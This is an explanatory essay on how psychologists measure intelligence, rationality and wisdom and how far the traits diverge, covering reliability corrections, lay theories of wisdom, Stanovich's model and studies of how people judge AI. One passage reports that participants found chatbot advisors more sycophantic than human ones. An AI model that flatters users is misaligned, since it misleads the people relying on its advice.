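# Intelligence, Rationality and Wisdom: What Psychology Shows About How Far They Come Apart

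## How can psychologists tell whether two mental traits are really different?

Intelligence, rationality and wisdom are qualities that people value in a mind, and psychologists study them mostly by giving people tests or questionnaires and comparing the scores. Intelligence tests are more than a century old. Tests of rational thinking and wisdom came later, and they allowed psychologists to measure how likely someone with one of these qualities is to have the others, which people had long wondered about. The question also comes up about artificial intelligence, because people disagree over whether a very capable AI would have to be wise. Some of them hold the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

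Isaac Newton is a familiar case of a brilliant person making a foolish decision. He knew finance well, since he ran the Royal Mint. *Isaac Newton and the perils of the financial South Sea* (Odlyzko, 2020) reconstructs his investments from financial records, many from the Bank of England's archives. Newton owned stock in the South Sea Company, and its price rose sharply in 1720. He sold in April at a profit of about £20,000. The price kept climbing, and in June he bought back in, close to the peak, and went on buying until nearly his whole fortune was in the stock. The price collapsed in September. Newton had been worth just over £30,000 before the bubble, and by the middle of 1721 he was worth about £20,000.

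The psychologist Keith Stanovich uses the word dysrationalia for a failure to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence. But it is hard to know how much we can conclude from Newton's story. Odlyzko reports that the bubble drew in an estimated 80 to 90% of British investors, and no direct evidence of Newton's reasons survives. Even if intelligence and good judgment nearly always went together, a few people would have one without the other, and they would make the best anecdotes. To find out how common such people are, psychologists have to measure both traits in a lot of people.

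### What a test score stands for

Nobody can observe intelligence directly. It is a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Researchers can't check a test against a construct the way an employer can check a typing test against actual typing, so they have to argue from a pattern of results. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Students with high scores sweat more when they hear that they have failed an exam, and their friends rate them as tense. The scores are almost unrelated to social class or career plans. That last result matters as much as the others because it is evidence against the rival interpretation that the test measures academic ambition.

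Psychologists can come to trust a test more than the judgments that first supported it. Early intelligence tests won acceptance partly because they agreed with schoolteachers. But by 1955, when Cronbach and Meehl described a child with an IQ of 135 whose teachers complained of stupidity, they said a psychologist would keep the score and look for something else, such as personality or study skills, to explain the complaint. Psychologists usually come to propose a second trait in this way. But a defender of the test could explain away any failure in the same way, so the second trait needs its own test.

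The evidence for general intelligence consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Scores on mental tests nearly always correlate positively, even when one test uses words and another uses numbers or shapes. Charles Spearman, the British psychologist who first described this pattern, proposed that one general factor, *g*, underlies it. Researchers estimate *g* using factor analysis, a procedure for finding a small number of dimensions that could account for the correlations.

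The measured size of *g* depends on which tests are included. Stankov (2017), in *Overemphasized “g”*, cites an average correlation of .29 between mental tests, with *g* accounting for about 35% of the total variation in scores. In five studies that also included sensory tasks, its share averaged about 24%. Psychologists disagree about whether *g* is a real capacity that people have more or less of, or a statistical summary of many overlapping processes. But the positive correlations between mental tests are among the best-replicated findings in psychology.

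Broader and narrower abilities sit below *g*, and the two that matter most here are fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through new problems without relying on learned knowledge. In a typical test, people identify the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Crystallized intelligence rests on acquired knowledge, and psychologists often measure it with vocabulary tests.

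### Allowing for error

Every test score contains some noise, because people guess, lose concentration or happen to get questions that suit them. Reliability is a number from 0 to 1 that describes how consistently a test measures whatever it measures. Researchers can estimate it by correlating scores on the odd-numbered questions with scores on the even-numbered ones, then adjusting for each half being shorter than the full test. They can also give the same people the test twice and correlate the two sets of scores.

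The two methods can give very different results. Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, gave 24 mental tests to 255 students and repeated them two weeks later. A test of comparing strings of letters had a reliability of .80 within a session, but scores on the first and second attempts correlated at only .34. A paper-folding test was reliable by both methods, at .84 and .78.

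Noise makes two traits look less alike than they are. Suppose intelligence and rationality were one and the same thing, and every test of either were half noise. The scores would then correlate at about .50, and a careless reader would announce two traits. Spearman worked out a correction:

true *r* = observed *r* ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests with reliabilities of .80 and .60 have an observed correlation of .30, the product of their reliabilities is .48, and its square root is about .69. Dividing .30 by .69 gives an estimated correlation of about .43 between the traits themselves. The traits are more closely related than the raw scores suggested, but still far from identical.

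Sometimes the correction changes the conclusion. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, analyzes data from 488 sixth-graders who filled in two questionnaires about how they saw themselves. The scores correlated at .57, which suggests two overlapping traits. But the reliabilities were only .56 and .55, and the formula gives a corrected correlation of about 1.03, above the maximum of 1. This can happen because the reliabilities are themselves estimates. Moss's method allows for this and puts the true correlation between .89 and 1, so the two questionnaires may well measure a single trait.

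Low reliability is a particular worry for tests that were first designed as laboratory experiments. Experimenters want a task on which nearly everybody shows the same effect, while researchers who study differences between people need a task that spreads them out. *The reliability paradox* shows that a task can be very good for experiments and poor for measuring individual differences. Many tests of rationality descend from experiments designed to show that people in general make a certain error, so a low correlation between one of these tests and an IQ test deserves some suspicion until the reliabilities are known.

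Researchers who have several tests of the same trait can also estimate a latent variable, which captures what those tests have in common. In the data of Robison and colleagues, single tests of fluid intelligence correlated with single tests of working memory (holding information in mind while using it) at between .19 and .41 on the first attempt, while the latent variables correlated at .72. Noise explains only part of this difference, since correcting for it with Spearman's formula would raise the average of the nine single-test correlations from .31 to only about .41. The rest of the rise occurs because a latent variable also leaves out whatever is peculiar to each test, such as a knack for number sequences. A large gap between two published correlations may therefore arise only because one is between latent variables and the other is between single tests.

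### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation describes a group, and most readers have little feel for what .22 or .54 would mean among the people they know. If both sets of scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and follow it jointly, there is an exact way to translate. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the chance that a person falls below the median, the midpoint of the group, on both traits at once: 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π, with the angle in radians. Half of all people are below the median on the second trait, so the chance of being below on the second but above on the first is 1/2 minus that amount. People above the median on the first trait make up half the group, so dividing by 1/2 gives the share of them who fall below the median on the other:

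1/2 − arcsin(*r*)/π

If two traits correlate at *r* = .22, about 43% of people in the upper half on one would be in the lower half on the other. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of .54 between latent variables for general intelligence and rationality in 331 people. Psychologists call that correlation strong, but about 32% of people in the upper half on intelligence would still be in the lower half on rationality.

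Newton was far above the cutoff for the upper half. The same mathematics gives the odds for someone two standard deviations above average on the first trait, a score of 130 on the usual IQ scale.

| Correlation | Above the median on one trait: share below it on the other | Two standard deviations above average on one trait: chance of being below average on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
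| .22 | 43% | 33% |
| .54 | 32% | 10% |
| .84 | 18% | 0.1% |

Mismatches are common near the middle of the range even when two traits are closely linked, and they become rare at the top only if the link is strong. Noise adds some spurious mismatches, because some people who look clever but irrational on a pair of tests scored below their usual level on one of them. In the worked example above, the observed correlation of .30 implies that 40% of people in the upper half on one test would score in the lower half on the other. Correcting for noise raises the correlation to .43 and lowers that share to 36%.

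### Four senses of "separate"

People who say two traits are separate may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can have no bearing on the others.

People who say that two traits are different may be talking about meaning. Choosing what best serves one's goals is a different idea from being able to solve unfamiliar puzzles, and we don't need an experiment to establish that. But ideas that differ in meaning can still apply to exactly the same things. "Triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" have different meanings, yet they describe the same triangles. Psychologists need data to find out whether the clever people are also the rational ones.

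More often, psychologists mean that the traits don't correlate too strongly, but there is no agreed cutoff. *Assessing Discriminant Validity through Structural Equation Modeling* quotes a definition by Rönkkö and Cho on which two measures are distinct if their correlation, after correction for error, is "low enough" for researchers to regard them so. In practice, researchers accept a lot of overlap. Robison and colleagues kept fluid intelligence and spatial ability as separate factors at a correlation of .84, though they thought a correlation of .90 between processing speed and one form of attention control needed further discussion. By that standard, two traits that correlate at .54 are clearly distinct, though still related. A correlation also depends on the group being measured, and it will usually be smaller in a group whose members are much alike, such as students at a selective university.

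A third possibility is that one trait is necessary but not sufficient for the other. Writing good poetry in a language requires knowing a fair number of its words, but many people with large vocabularies write bad poetry. On a graph with vocabulary on the horizontal axis and poetic skill on the vertical axis, the points would fill a triangle, leaving the upper left corner empty. Researchers cannot detect this pattern from a single correlation, because a triangle and an even oval of points can give the same *r*. The percentages in the table assume an oval and would be wrong for a triangle. To test whether one trait is necessary for another, researchers have to look at the shape of the data, especially whether anyone scores low on the supposedly necessary trait and high on the other.

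Finally, two traits may differ in how they change across generations or in what they predict. Scores for fluid and crystallized intelligence correlate, but *To g or Not to g?* notes that fluid scores have tended to rise more than crystallized scores from one generation to the next, so whatever drives the increase affects the two unequally. For rationality, Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Bruine de Bruin and others, in which people who did worse on tests of decision-making reported more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

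Evidence like this is attractive because it bears on why a second trait would matter, but it can easily appear when there is no second trait. Suppose two tests, with reliabilities of .80 and .60, measure exactly the same trait, and that trait correlates at .50 with some life outcome. A researcher who controls for scores on the more reliable test will still find a correlation of about .12 between the other test and the outcome. This happens because the more reliable test still measures the trait with some error, so the other test adds a little information about it. If a rationality test adds only slightly to what an intelligence test predicts, that is therefore weak evidence of a separate trait, unless the researchers have allowed for error in the intelligence test.

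### Names that mislead

All of this assumes that a test measures what its name suggests. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they measure different things because their names differ. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* describes two widely used tests of "reading comprehension" whose scores correlated at just .21 in one study of average to very skilled readers and .15 in another.

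Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, searched for such cases by using a language model to compare the wording of 459 personality scales with their labels. They flagged 340 pairs of scales as possible jingle fallacies and 164 as possible jangle fallacies. These totals depend on cutoffs that Wulff and Mata call arbitrary, but the individual cases are easy to check by reading the questions. For example, one "orderliness" scale has questions about leaving a mess in one's room, while another has questions about disliking routine. A "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale share seven questions.

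When the wording of two measures does not settle whether they assess the same trait, Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, recommends comparing how each correlates with other variables. The correlations should be similar if the trait is the same, and should differ in at least one way that a researcher can predict in advance if the traits are different. Labels are especially likely to mislead researchers about rationality and wisdom, because both words had everyday meanings long before anyone used them to name a test.

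## What do ordinary people mean by "intelligent" and "wise"?

One way to judge whether a test of wisdom measures wisdom is to find out what people mean by the word. An implicit theory is the conception of a trait that people hold and use to judge others. Researchers also build explicit theories, which they test against how people perform. Asking people to define wisdom is of limited help because their answers vary so much, from knowledge gained through traumatic experiences to intellect and rationality (Grossmann, 2023).

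Researchers usually ask about words or behaviors instead. Some people list things a wise person does, and others then rate how typical each item is or judge which items go together. Vivian Clayton began this kind of work on wisdom in the 1970s. *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985) reports that she asked younger, middle-aged and older adults to rate the similarity of every pair of words in a set of twelve, which included "experienced", "gentle", "intuitive" and "intelligent". For a later study, published with James Birren in 1980, she added "wise", "aged" and "myself", making 105 pairs.

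Multidimensional scaling turns such ratings into a map. Each word is a point, and the more similar people think two words are, the closer together their points lie. One could draw a rough map of a country in the same way from a table of the distances between its towns. The researcher then names each direction on the map, or dimension, based on the words at its ends.

Naming the dimensions takes some interpretation. Ardelt (2017), in *Measuring Wisdom and Its Relation to Character and Virtues*, reports three from the 1980 study: cognitive ("knowledgeable", "intelligent"), reflective ("introspective", "intuitive") and affective ("empathetic", "gentle"). Sternberg's summary of Clayton's work has only the reflective and affective dimensions, with a hint of a third related to age. In both accounts, people's idea of wisdom included kindness as well as thought. Older people made finer distinctions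 among the words than younger people did.

### Intelligence and wisdom side by side

Clayton mapped only people's ideas of wisdom. Sternberg ran a preliminary study and four experiments to compare people's ideas of wisdom with their ideas of intelligence and creativity.

In the preliminary study, 97 professors of art, business, philosophy and physics listed behaviors typical of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person in their own field. Only 17% of the professors who received the questionnaire returned it. Seventeen residents of New Haven, who answered a newspaper advertisement, did the same for people in general. Sternberg kept every behavior that came up at least twice, which left 107 to 138 behaviors for each group of professors and 156 for the laypeople.

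In the first experiment, 285 other professors and 30 laypeople rated the behaviors on their own group's list from 1 to 9. They gave each behavior three ratings, for how typical it was of an ideally intelligent person, an ideally creative person and an ideally wise person. Sternberg averaged the ratings for each behavior and correlated the averages.

| Group | Intelligence and wisdom | Intelligence and creativity | Creativity and wisdom |
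|---|---|---|---|
| Art professors | .78 | .55 | .48 |
| Business professors | .51 | .29 | −.24 |
| Philosophy professors | .42 | .56 | .37 |
| Physics professors | .68 | .64 | .14 |
| Laypeople | .75 | .33 | .27 |

Every group except the philosophers thought intelligence was closer to wisdom than to creativity. Business professors thought creative behaviors tended to be unwise. Sternberg attributes this to people expecting a wise person to preserve the lessons of experience and a creative person to defy them.

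These correlations are across behaviors, not people, so we can't infer from them how many intelligent people are wise. The .75 for laypeople means that they thought mostly the same behaviors were typical of an ideally intelligent person and an ideally wise one.

The correlations also depend on which behaviors were listed. Every behavior came from someone describing an ideal person. If the lists had included foolish behaviors, such as ignoring good advice, people would presumably have rated them low for both intelligence and wisdom, and the correlations would have been higher. Because each group rated a different list, the low correlation for philosophers doesn't show that they distinguish intelligence from wisdom more sharply than artists do.

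The professors' descriptions did differ in content, often in ways that suited their work. Philosophers thought an intelligent person could find subtle mistakes in an argument and invent counterexamples, while a wise one would resist fads, avoid jargon and not become obsessed with a single theory. Physicists associated intelligence with precise mathematical thinking, and wisdom with knowing whether the solution to a problem was likely to matter and understanding the human and political side of science. Business professors thought a wise person knew when not to act.

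### What only wisdom contained

In the second experiment, Sternberg studied how the parts of each idea fit together. He gave 40 Yale students the 40 behaviors that laypeople had rated most typical of each trait, without telling them what the behaviors on each list had in common. The students sorted the behaviors into piles according to which were "likely to be found together" in a person. Scaling then produced three dimensions for intelligence, four for creativity and three for wisdom, and Sternberg named both ends of each dimension.

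| Trait | Components (each pair marks the two ends of one dimension) |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | Practical problem-solving and verbal ability; intellectual balance and goal orientation; contextual intelligence and fluid thought |
| Creativity | Unconventionality and intellectuality; aesthetic taste and decisional skill; perspicacity and drive for accomplishment; inquisitiveness and intuition |
| Wisdom | Reasoning ability and sagacity; learning from ideas and surroundings, and judgment; quick use of information and perspicacity |

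Laypeople's ideas of intelligence and wisdom overlapped most in reasoning. Most of the behaviors under practical problem-solving, a part of intelligence, also appeared under reasoning ability, a part of wisdom. These included having a logical mind and applying knowledge to particular problems. One shared item was "has rationality: ability to reason clearly", so these laypeople thought of rationality as part of both.

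Much of what distinguished wisdom from intelligence was grouped under sagacity. A sagacious person shows concern for others, considers advice, listens well, is fair and knows themselves. Wisdom also included taking the long view, having age or long experience, and offering solutions "on the side of right and truth". Intelligence included none of these traits, but it did include some that wisdom lacked, such as a good vocabulary, quick thinking and a high IQ.

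The boundary between intelligence and wisdom isn't fixed, though. In a 1981 study by Sternberg and three colleagues, laypeople's idea of intelligence included social competence, which covered traits such as admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are. In the 1985 results, admitting a mistake came under wisdom.

Reasoning ability and sagacity lay at opposite ends of wisdom's main dimension, which means that the students tended to sort them into different piles. Each pile stood for behaviors that go together in a person, so the students apparently thought that good reasoners and good listeners were often different people. If so, the ordinary idea of wisdom combines qualities that people don't expect to find together very often.

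### Judging described people

People might not judge individuals by the ideal they describe. To check this, Sternberg wrote 54 short letters of recommendation, each made up of four to six behaviors from the lists. Forty New Haven adults then rated the people in the letters. Gerald, for example, could grasp complex situations and was good at solving problems. Doris thought quickly, questioned society's assumptions and was not materialistic.

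Sternberg predicted Gerald's wisdom rating by averaging the wisdom ratings that laypeople in the first experiment had given to the behaviors in Gerald's letter, and he predicted the other ratings the same way. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at .89 for intelligence, .89 for creativity and .96 for wisdom. People therefore seem to use these implicit theories when they judge others, at least from written descriptions. Whether a letter had a man's name or a woman's made almost no difference.

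But the participants hardly distinguished intelligence from wisdom. Their average ratings of the two correlated at .94 across the letters, compared with .69 for intelligence and creativity and .62 for wisdom and creativity. Averaging over many raters raises such correlations by removing much of the noise in individual judgments. The participants also had only a few sentences to judge from, and a good general impression can raise every rating a person receives (a halo effect).

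Stephen Holliday and Michael Chandler found a much sharper division in *Older but Not Wiser?* (1986), a series of studies with about 500 participants in all, by the count of Sternberg (2005). Young, middle-aged and older adults described wise people, which gave 79 distinct attributes. Others then rated how often each attribute is true of wise people, from 1 (almost never) to 7 (almost always). A factor analysis of the ratings gave five factors: exceptional understanding, judgment and communication skills, general competence, interpersonal skills, and social unobtrusiveness. Sternberg's components do not include social unobtrusiveness.

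Holliday's 1983 dissertation, *A psychological analysis of the concept of wisdom*, which appears to report the same project, also covers descriptions of intelligent people and other types of people. Holliday checked how much the descriptions overlapped and concluded that wisdom was "largely independent of other competency descriptors". This is hard to reconcile with Sternberg's figure of .94.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the questions are asked. When people describe an intelligent person in their own words, few may think to mention taking advice. If a researcher asks the same people whether an ideally intelligent person takes advice, they may well say yes. Free descriptions therefore emphasize what distinguishes intelligence from wisdom and leave out shared features that show up in ratings. People can think the two have different central features and still expect an intelligent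 person to have most of the features of a wise one, and vice versa.

People also differ in ways that averages don't show. Ardelt reports that Glück and Bluck (2011) found that some people think of wisdom mainly as knowledge and reflection, while others give compassion equal weight.

### Wisdom in other countries

Nearly all of this evidence came from North America, and early comparisons suggested that "wise" might mean different things in different cultures. In a 2000 study by Takahashi and Bordia, which Sternberg summarizes, American and Australian participants judged "wise" closest in meaning to "experienced" and "knowledgeable" and furthest from "discreet", whereas Indian and Japanese participants judged it closest to "discreet". Yang's 2001 study of 616 Taiwanese Chinese people found four factors of wisdom, including one for modesty and unobtrusiveness and another for benevolence and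 compassion.

The largest comparison so far found more agreement. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, surveyed about 2,700 people in 16 samples, including Zulu speakers in South Africa and Meitei speakers in India. They asked about ten particular people rather than about words: a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a fair person, people aged 12, 45 and 75, and the participant.

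Each participant compared one of these targets with the others. For each pair, they imagined both people facing a difficult choice with no clear right or wrong answer, and said which was more likely to behave in each of 19 ways, such as thinking logically or caring for others' feelings. Each participant made up to 171 judgments across nine comparisons. Comparing people in pairs reduces the effect of some participants, and some cultures, giving higher ratings than others. Afterwards, participants rated how wise, knowledgeable and understanding each target was.

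Rudnev and colleagues used 16 of the 19 characteristics in their main analysis and found two dimensions underlying the answers. Reflective orientation covers thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. Socio-emotional awareness covers caring for others' feelings, considering their perspectives, attending to one's own emotions and recognizing that one might be wrong. The researchers grouped their samples into eight cultural regions and found the same two dimensions in each. Participants rated the doctor and the scientist highest on reflective orientation, and the teacher and the fair person highest on socio-emotional awareness.

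Reflective orientation correlated more strongly with ratings of wisdom (.47) than socio-emotional awareness did (.23). The correlations with ratings of being knowledgeable were similar (.50 and .21), while those with ratings of being understanding were closer to each other (.43 and .33).

In a model that included both reflection and socio-emotional awareness, awareness had a negative effect on wisdom ratings. Participants tended to see reflective people as emotionally aware too (the two dimensions correlated at .69). If awareness were connected with wisdom only through reflection, its correlation with wisdom ratings would be about .69 × .47, or .32, but it was only .23. So among people who seemed equally reflective, participants tended to rate the more emotionally aware ones as less wise. For example, they saw the scientist and the teacher as about equally reflective and the teacher as more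 aware, but they rated the scientist as wiser.

The effect changed with how reflective the person seemed. In the pooled model, the effect of one extra unit of socio-emotional awareness on the wisdom rating is roughly:

−.15 + .09 × reflective orientation

For someone of average reflective orientation, more awareness goes with a slightly lower rating. It goes with a higher rating only for someone more than about 1.7 units above average. The people whom participants rated wisest were therefore high on both dimensions, while those they rated least wise were unreflective but moderately caring. This also fits Sternberg's results, because Sternberg asked about an ideally wise person, whom people would imagine as highly reflective, and concern for others makes such a person seem wiser.

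Rudnev and colleagues suggest that reflective orientation is necessary for people to see someone as wise. Their model is consistent with this, but it describes average trends, so it doesn't show whether participants ever rate an unreflective person as very wise.

Nor was agreement across countries complete. The negative effect of socio-emotional awareness was statistically significant in five regions, but not in North America, South America or Morocco. Participants in different regions also agreed less about which targets were emotionally aware than about which were reflective. The samples were not representative, and those from Canada, the United States, Ecuador and Peru were made up of university students. Since everyone answered questions about the same 19 characteristics, the questionnaire itself may have made the answers more alike. If people in some culture put great weight on a quality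 missing from the list, such as discretion, their answers could not have shown it.

### Do people call AI systems intelligent, rational or wise?

People describe AI as rational. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 participants rated how a decision-maker chooses, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average was 8.35 for a typical AI and 4.33 for a typical person. In a second experiment, 626 participants received an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, and if they refused, neither side got anything. About 49% accepted when they believed the offer came from an AI, compared with 37% when they believed it came from a human. People may become more calculating when they expect the other side to be, or they may just feel less need to punish an AI for being unfair.

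Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to remove this impression. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding. They judged the chatbots more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors, and also more sycophantic. The advice made no difference to their donations.

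People also credit AI systems with some of the social abilities they associate with wise people. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) reports that laypeople already regard systems they have used as socially intelligent, though they rate the systems much higher on some social abilities than on others.

The research closest to the question of wisdom is about morality. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, told British participants about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some participants read that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI extremely intelligent, and others read that experts had found very low intelligence. Those who read about high intelligence expected Tom or OmegaAI to be more moral.

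These participants may have meant only that a clever AI would understand moral rules better, so Myers and Everett repeated the experiment, defining intelligence more narrowly as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. They also asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. In one version, 362 participants rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough that made him or it much more intelligent. Ratings of moral competence rose most, but ratings of moral motivation also rose. The standardized increase in motivation ratings was about twice as large for the AI (1.07) as for Tom (0.56).

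Many people therefore seem to expect a more capable AI to have better motives, even when researchers have defined capability to exclude motives. They could still accept the orthogonality thesis, which allows intelligence and good goals to go together in practice. Myers and Everett point out that more capable AI models currently tend to match human moral judgments better, largely because developers have trained them to. A participant who had noticed this pattern could give the same answers without having any view about its cause.

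Myers and Everett did not ask whether OmegaAI was wise, and there is much less evidence about that word than about "rational" or "moral". If people judged AI systems as they judge other people, the results of Rudnev and colleagues suggest they might call a system fairly wise for its reasoning alone, and wiser if it also seemed to care about others. This is a guess, because all ten targets in that study were human, and people may well think that wisdom requires having lived a life.

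### What word use can settle

Studies of implicit theories can show whether a psychological test measures what people would expect from its name. Most people take wisdom to include good reasoning as well as qualities such as fairness and willingness to take advice, so a test of "wisdom" that covered only reasoning and knowledge would miss part of what they mean.

But these studies can't show how often the qualities occur together. People who expect intelligent people to be wise may be wrong. Sternberg similarly argues that an account of an implicit theory is correct if it captures what people think, while an explicit theory has to explain how people actually perform.

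One of Sternberg's experiments shows how different ordinary people's ideas of intelligence and wisdom can be. Thirty New Haven adults rated how well the behaviors on the laypeople's lists described them, and Sternberg measured how closely each person's ratings matched those of an ideally intelligent person and an ideally wise one. The match with the intelligent ideal correlated at .48 with a nonverbal intelligence test. The match with the wise ideal had almost no correlation with that test (−.01), but it correlated at .38 and .46 with two tests of social intelligence. When people rated strangers described in letters, however, their ratings of intelligence and wisdom correlated at .94.

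The −.01 comes from only 30 people, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −.37 and .35. People who describe themselves as wise may also be mistaken. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the .94 as an estimate of how strongly the traits themselves correlate.

Word use can still affect such estimates, because psychologists have implicit theories too and draw on them when they design tests. If they believe that wise people reason well, they will probably give credit for good reasoning when they score a wisdom test. Scores on that test will then correlate with intelligence scores partly because of how the psychologists understood the word "wise".

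## How does Stanovich separate rationality from intelligence?

The laypeople in Sternberg's study counted clear reasoning as part of intelligence, and Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, notes that people sometimes use "rationality" and "intelligence" interchangeably. Stanovich thinks this usage obscures a difference between how psychologists define intelligence and what IQ tests measure. Many psychologists define it to include good judgment or adapting well to one's circumstances. But the IQ tests in common use don't assess judgment or decision-making, as Stanovich (2018) argues in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*.

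Stanovich therefore reserves the word "intelligence" for the abilities that intelligence tests measure. This is a choice of terminology, and other researchers prefer a broader meaning. *Intelligence and Moral Development*, for example, cites a definition that includes the capacity to "think with rationality". By that definition, a person who reasons badly is to that extent less intelligent, whatever their IQ.

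Stanovich divides rationality into two kinds. The first, instrumental rationality, is choosing what best serves one's goals, given one's beliefs. Economists define this precisely as choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 20% chance of winning £50 is worth £10 on average, so someone who cared only about the average payoff shouldn't pay £12 for it.

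Epistemic rationality is about beliefs, and Stanovich has described it in two ways. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, require beliefs to fit the available evidence, while Stanovich's 2018 article requires them to be true. A juror who convicts an innocent person because of skillfully forged evidence meets only the first requirement. Fit with the evidence is a better standard for judging how well someone thinks, since reasoning can't correct for misleading evidence that the person has no reason to doubt.

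### Three parts of the mind

The theory starts by distinguishing two types of mental process. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run by themselves when triggered. Fluent readers, for instance, can't look at a short word without reading it. Type 2 processes rely heavily on working memory and support hypothetical thinking, according to Evans and Stanovich (2013). Psychologists have described the two types in many other ways, such as "fast" and "slow", but *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing* treats these as features that need not occur together.

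Hypothetical thinking requires what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping an imagined world separate from the real one. Someone who wonders what life would be like after selling their house has to imagine no longer owning it without starting to believe that they have sold it. They have to maintain this separation for as long as they are thinking about it, which takes effort.

Stanovich's own contribution is to split Type 2 thinking in two, which gives a three-part model. The autonomous mind consists of the Type 1 processes. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to sustain a decoupled simulation, and IQ tests mostly measure this capacity. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, beliefs and habits of thought, which determine whether the person interrupts an automatic response and starts thinking hypothetically. On this model, someone could be very good at thinking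 hypothetically but seldom do it.

### Best effort and ordinary effort

Psychologists distinguish tests of maximum performance, which measure the best a person can do, from tests of typical performance, which measure what the person usually does. IQ tests measure maximum performance. The instructions make the problem clear, and the questions don't contain tempting wrong answers. Test-takers know they need to concentrate, so the test gives little information about whether they would concentrate without being told.

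Heuristics-and-biases tasks tempt people into a known error. In the most famous one, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read that Linda cares deeply about discrimination and social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more likely, but the description makes it feel more likely. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, cite the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who knew the right answer but still felt drawn to the wrong one.

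Critics complain that people can reasonably take the Linda problem as a question about which description fits her better. Stanovich and Toplak reply that this ambiguity makes the task useful, because it shows whether people think of the statistical interpretation on their own. That seems right for situations that clearly call for statistics, such as choosing a medical treatment. It is less convincing for a question about a stranger's personality, where someone who chooses the description that fits better may have understood probability well and answered a different question.

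Even these tasks aren't a pure measure of typical performance, because people know they are being tested. Stanovich says only that they come closer to measuring typical performance than IQ tests do.

To show why the difference matters, Stanovich borrows a thought experiment from the psychologist Jonathan Baron. Suppose everyone in North America took a harmless pill one night and woke up able to hold one more item in working memory. Baron and Stanovich expect that little would change. People would still misjudge risks and choose useless medical treatments, but they would do so faster. This is only a prediction, and Stanovich's own model suggests it is a little too strong, because the pill would help people who notice that their first answer is wrong but can't hold enough in mind to work out a better one.

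### The bat and the ball

The economist Shane Frederick included this problem in a 2005 test of cognitive reflection. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *b*, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so:

*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives *b* = 0.05

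The ball costs 5 cents. Stanovich and West report that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, although they could all have done the algebra.

*“Dysrationalia” Among University Students* (Erceg, Galić and Bubić, 2019) uses the problem to illustrate the three-part model. The autonomous mind produces the answer "10 cents". The person then has to suspect, using the reflective mind, that this answer might be wrong. Finally, they need enough algorithmic capacity and knowledge to set 10 cents aside and calculate the right price.

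People can therefore fail in several ways. Many write down 10 cents without noticing that anything is wrong. Others doubt that answer and start to check it, but lose track of the calculation and fall back on it. Still others know that 10 cents is wrong but don't know how to find the right price. Stanovich's *Overcoming Miserly Processing* lists the requirements as detection, override and mindware. Mindware means the rules, procedures and strategies that people use to think rationally. Stanovich took the word from the cognitive scientist David Perkins, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense*.

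The bat-and-ball problem needs so little mindware that it mainly tests whether people notice and correct the error. Stanovich and West give another problem in which knowledge matters more. A virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it always detects the virus in people who have it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus? The most common answer is 95%. The correct calculation uses Bayes' rule:

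(0.001 × 1) ÷ (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

Someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the virus. Among 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 of the others test positive by mistake. A doctor who had never learned to account for how rare a disease is could think hard about this problem and still get it wrong.

People can also put some effort into a problem, but too little. Suppose Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people say they can't tell, according to Big Think's *Why do smart people do dumb things?*, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes either way, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. People who get this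 wrong have usually thought about the problem without working through both possibilities.

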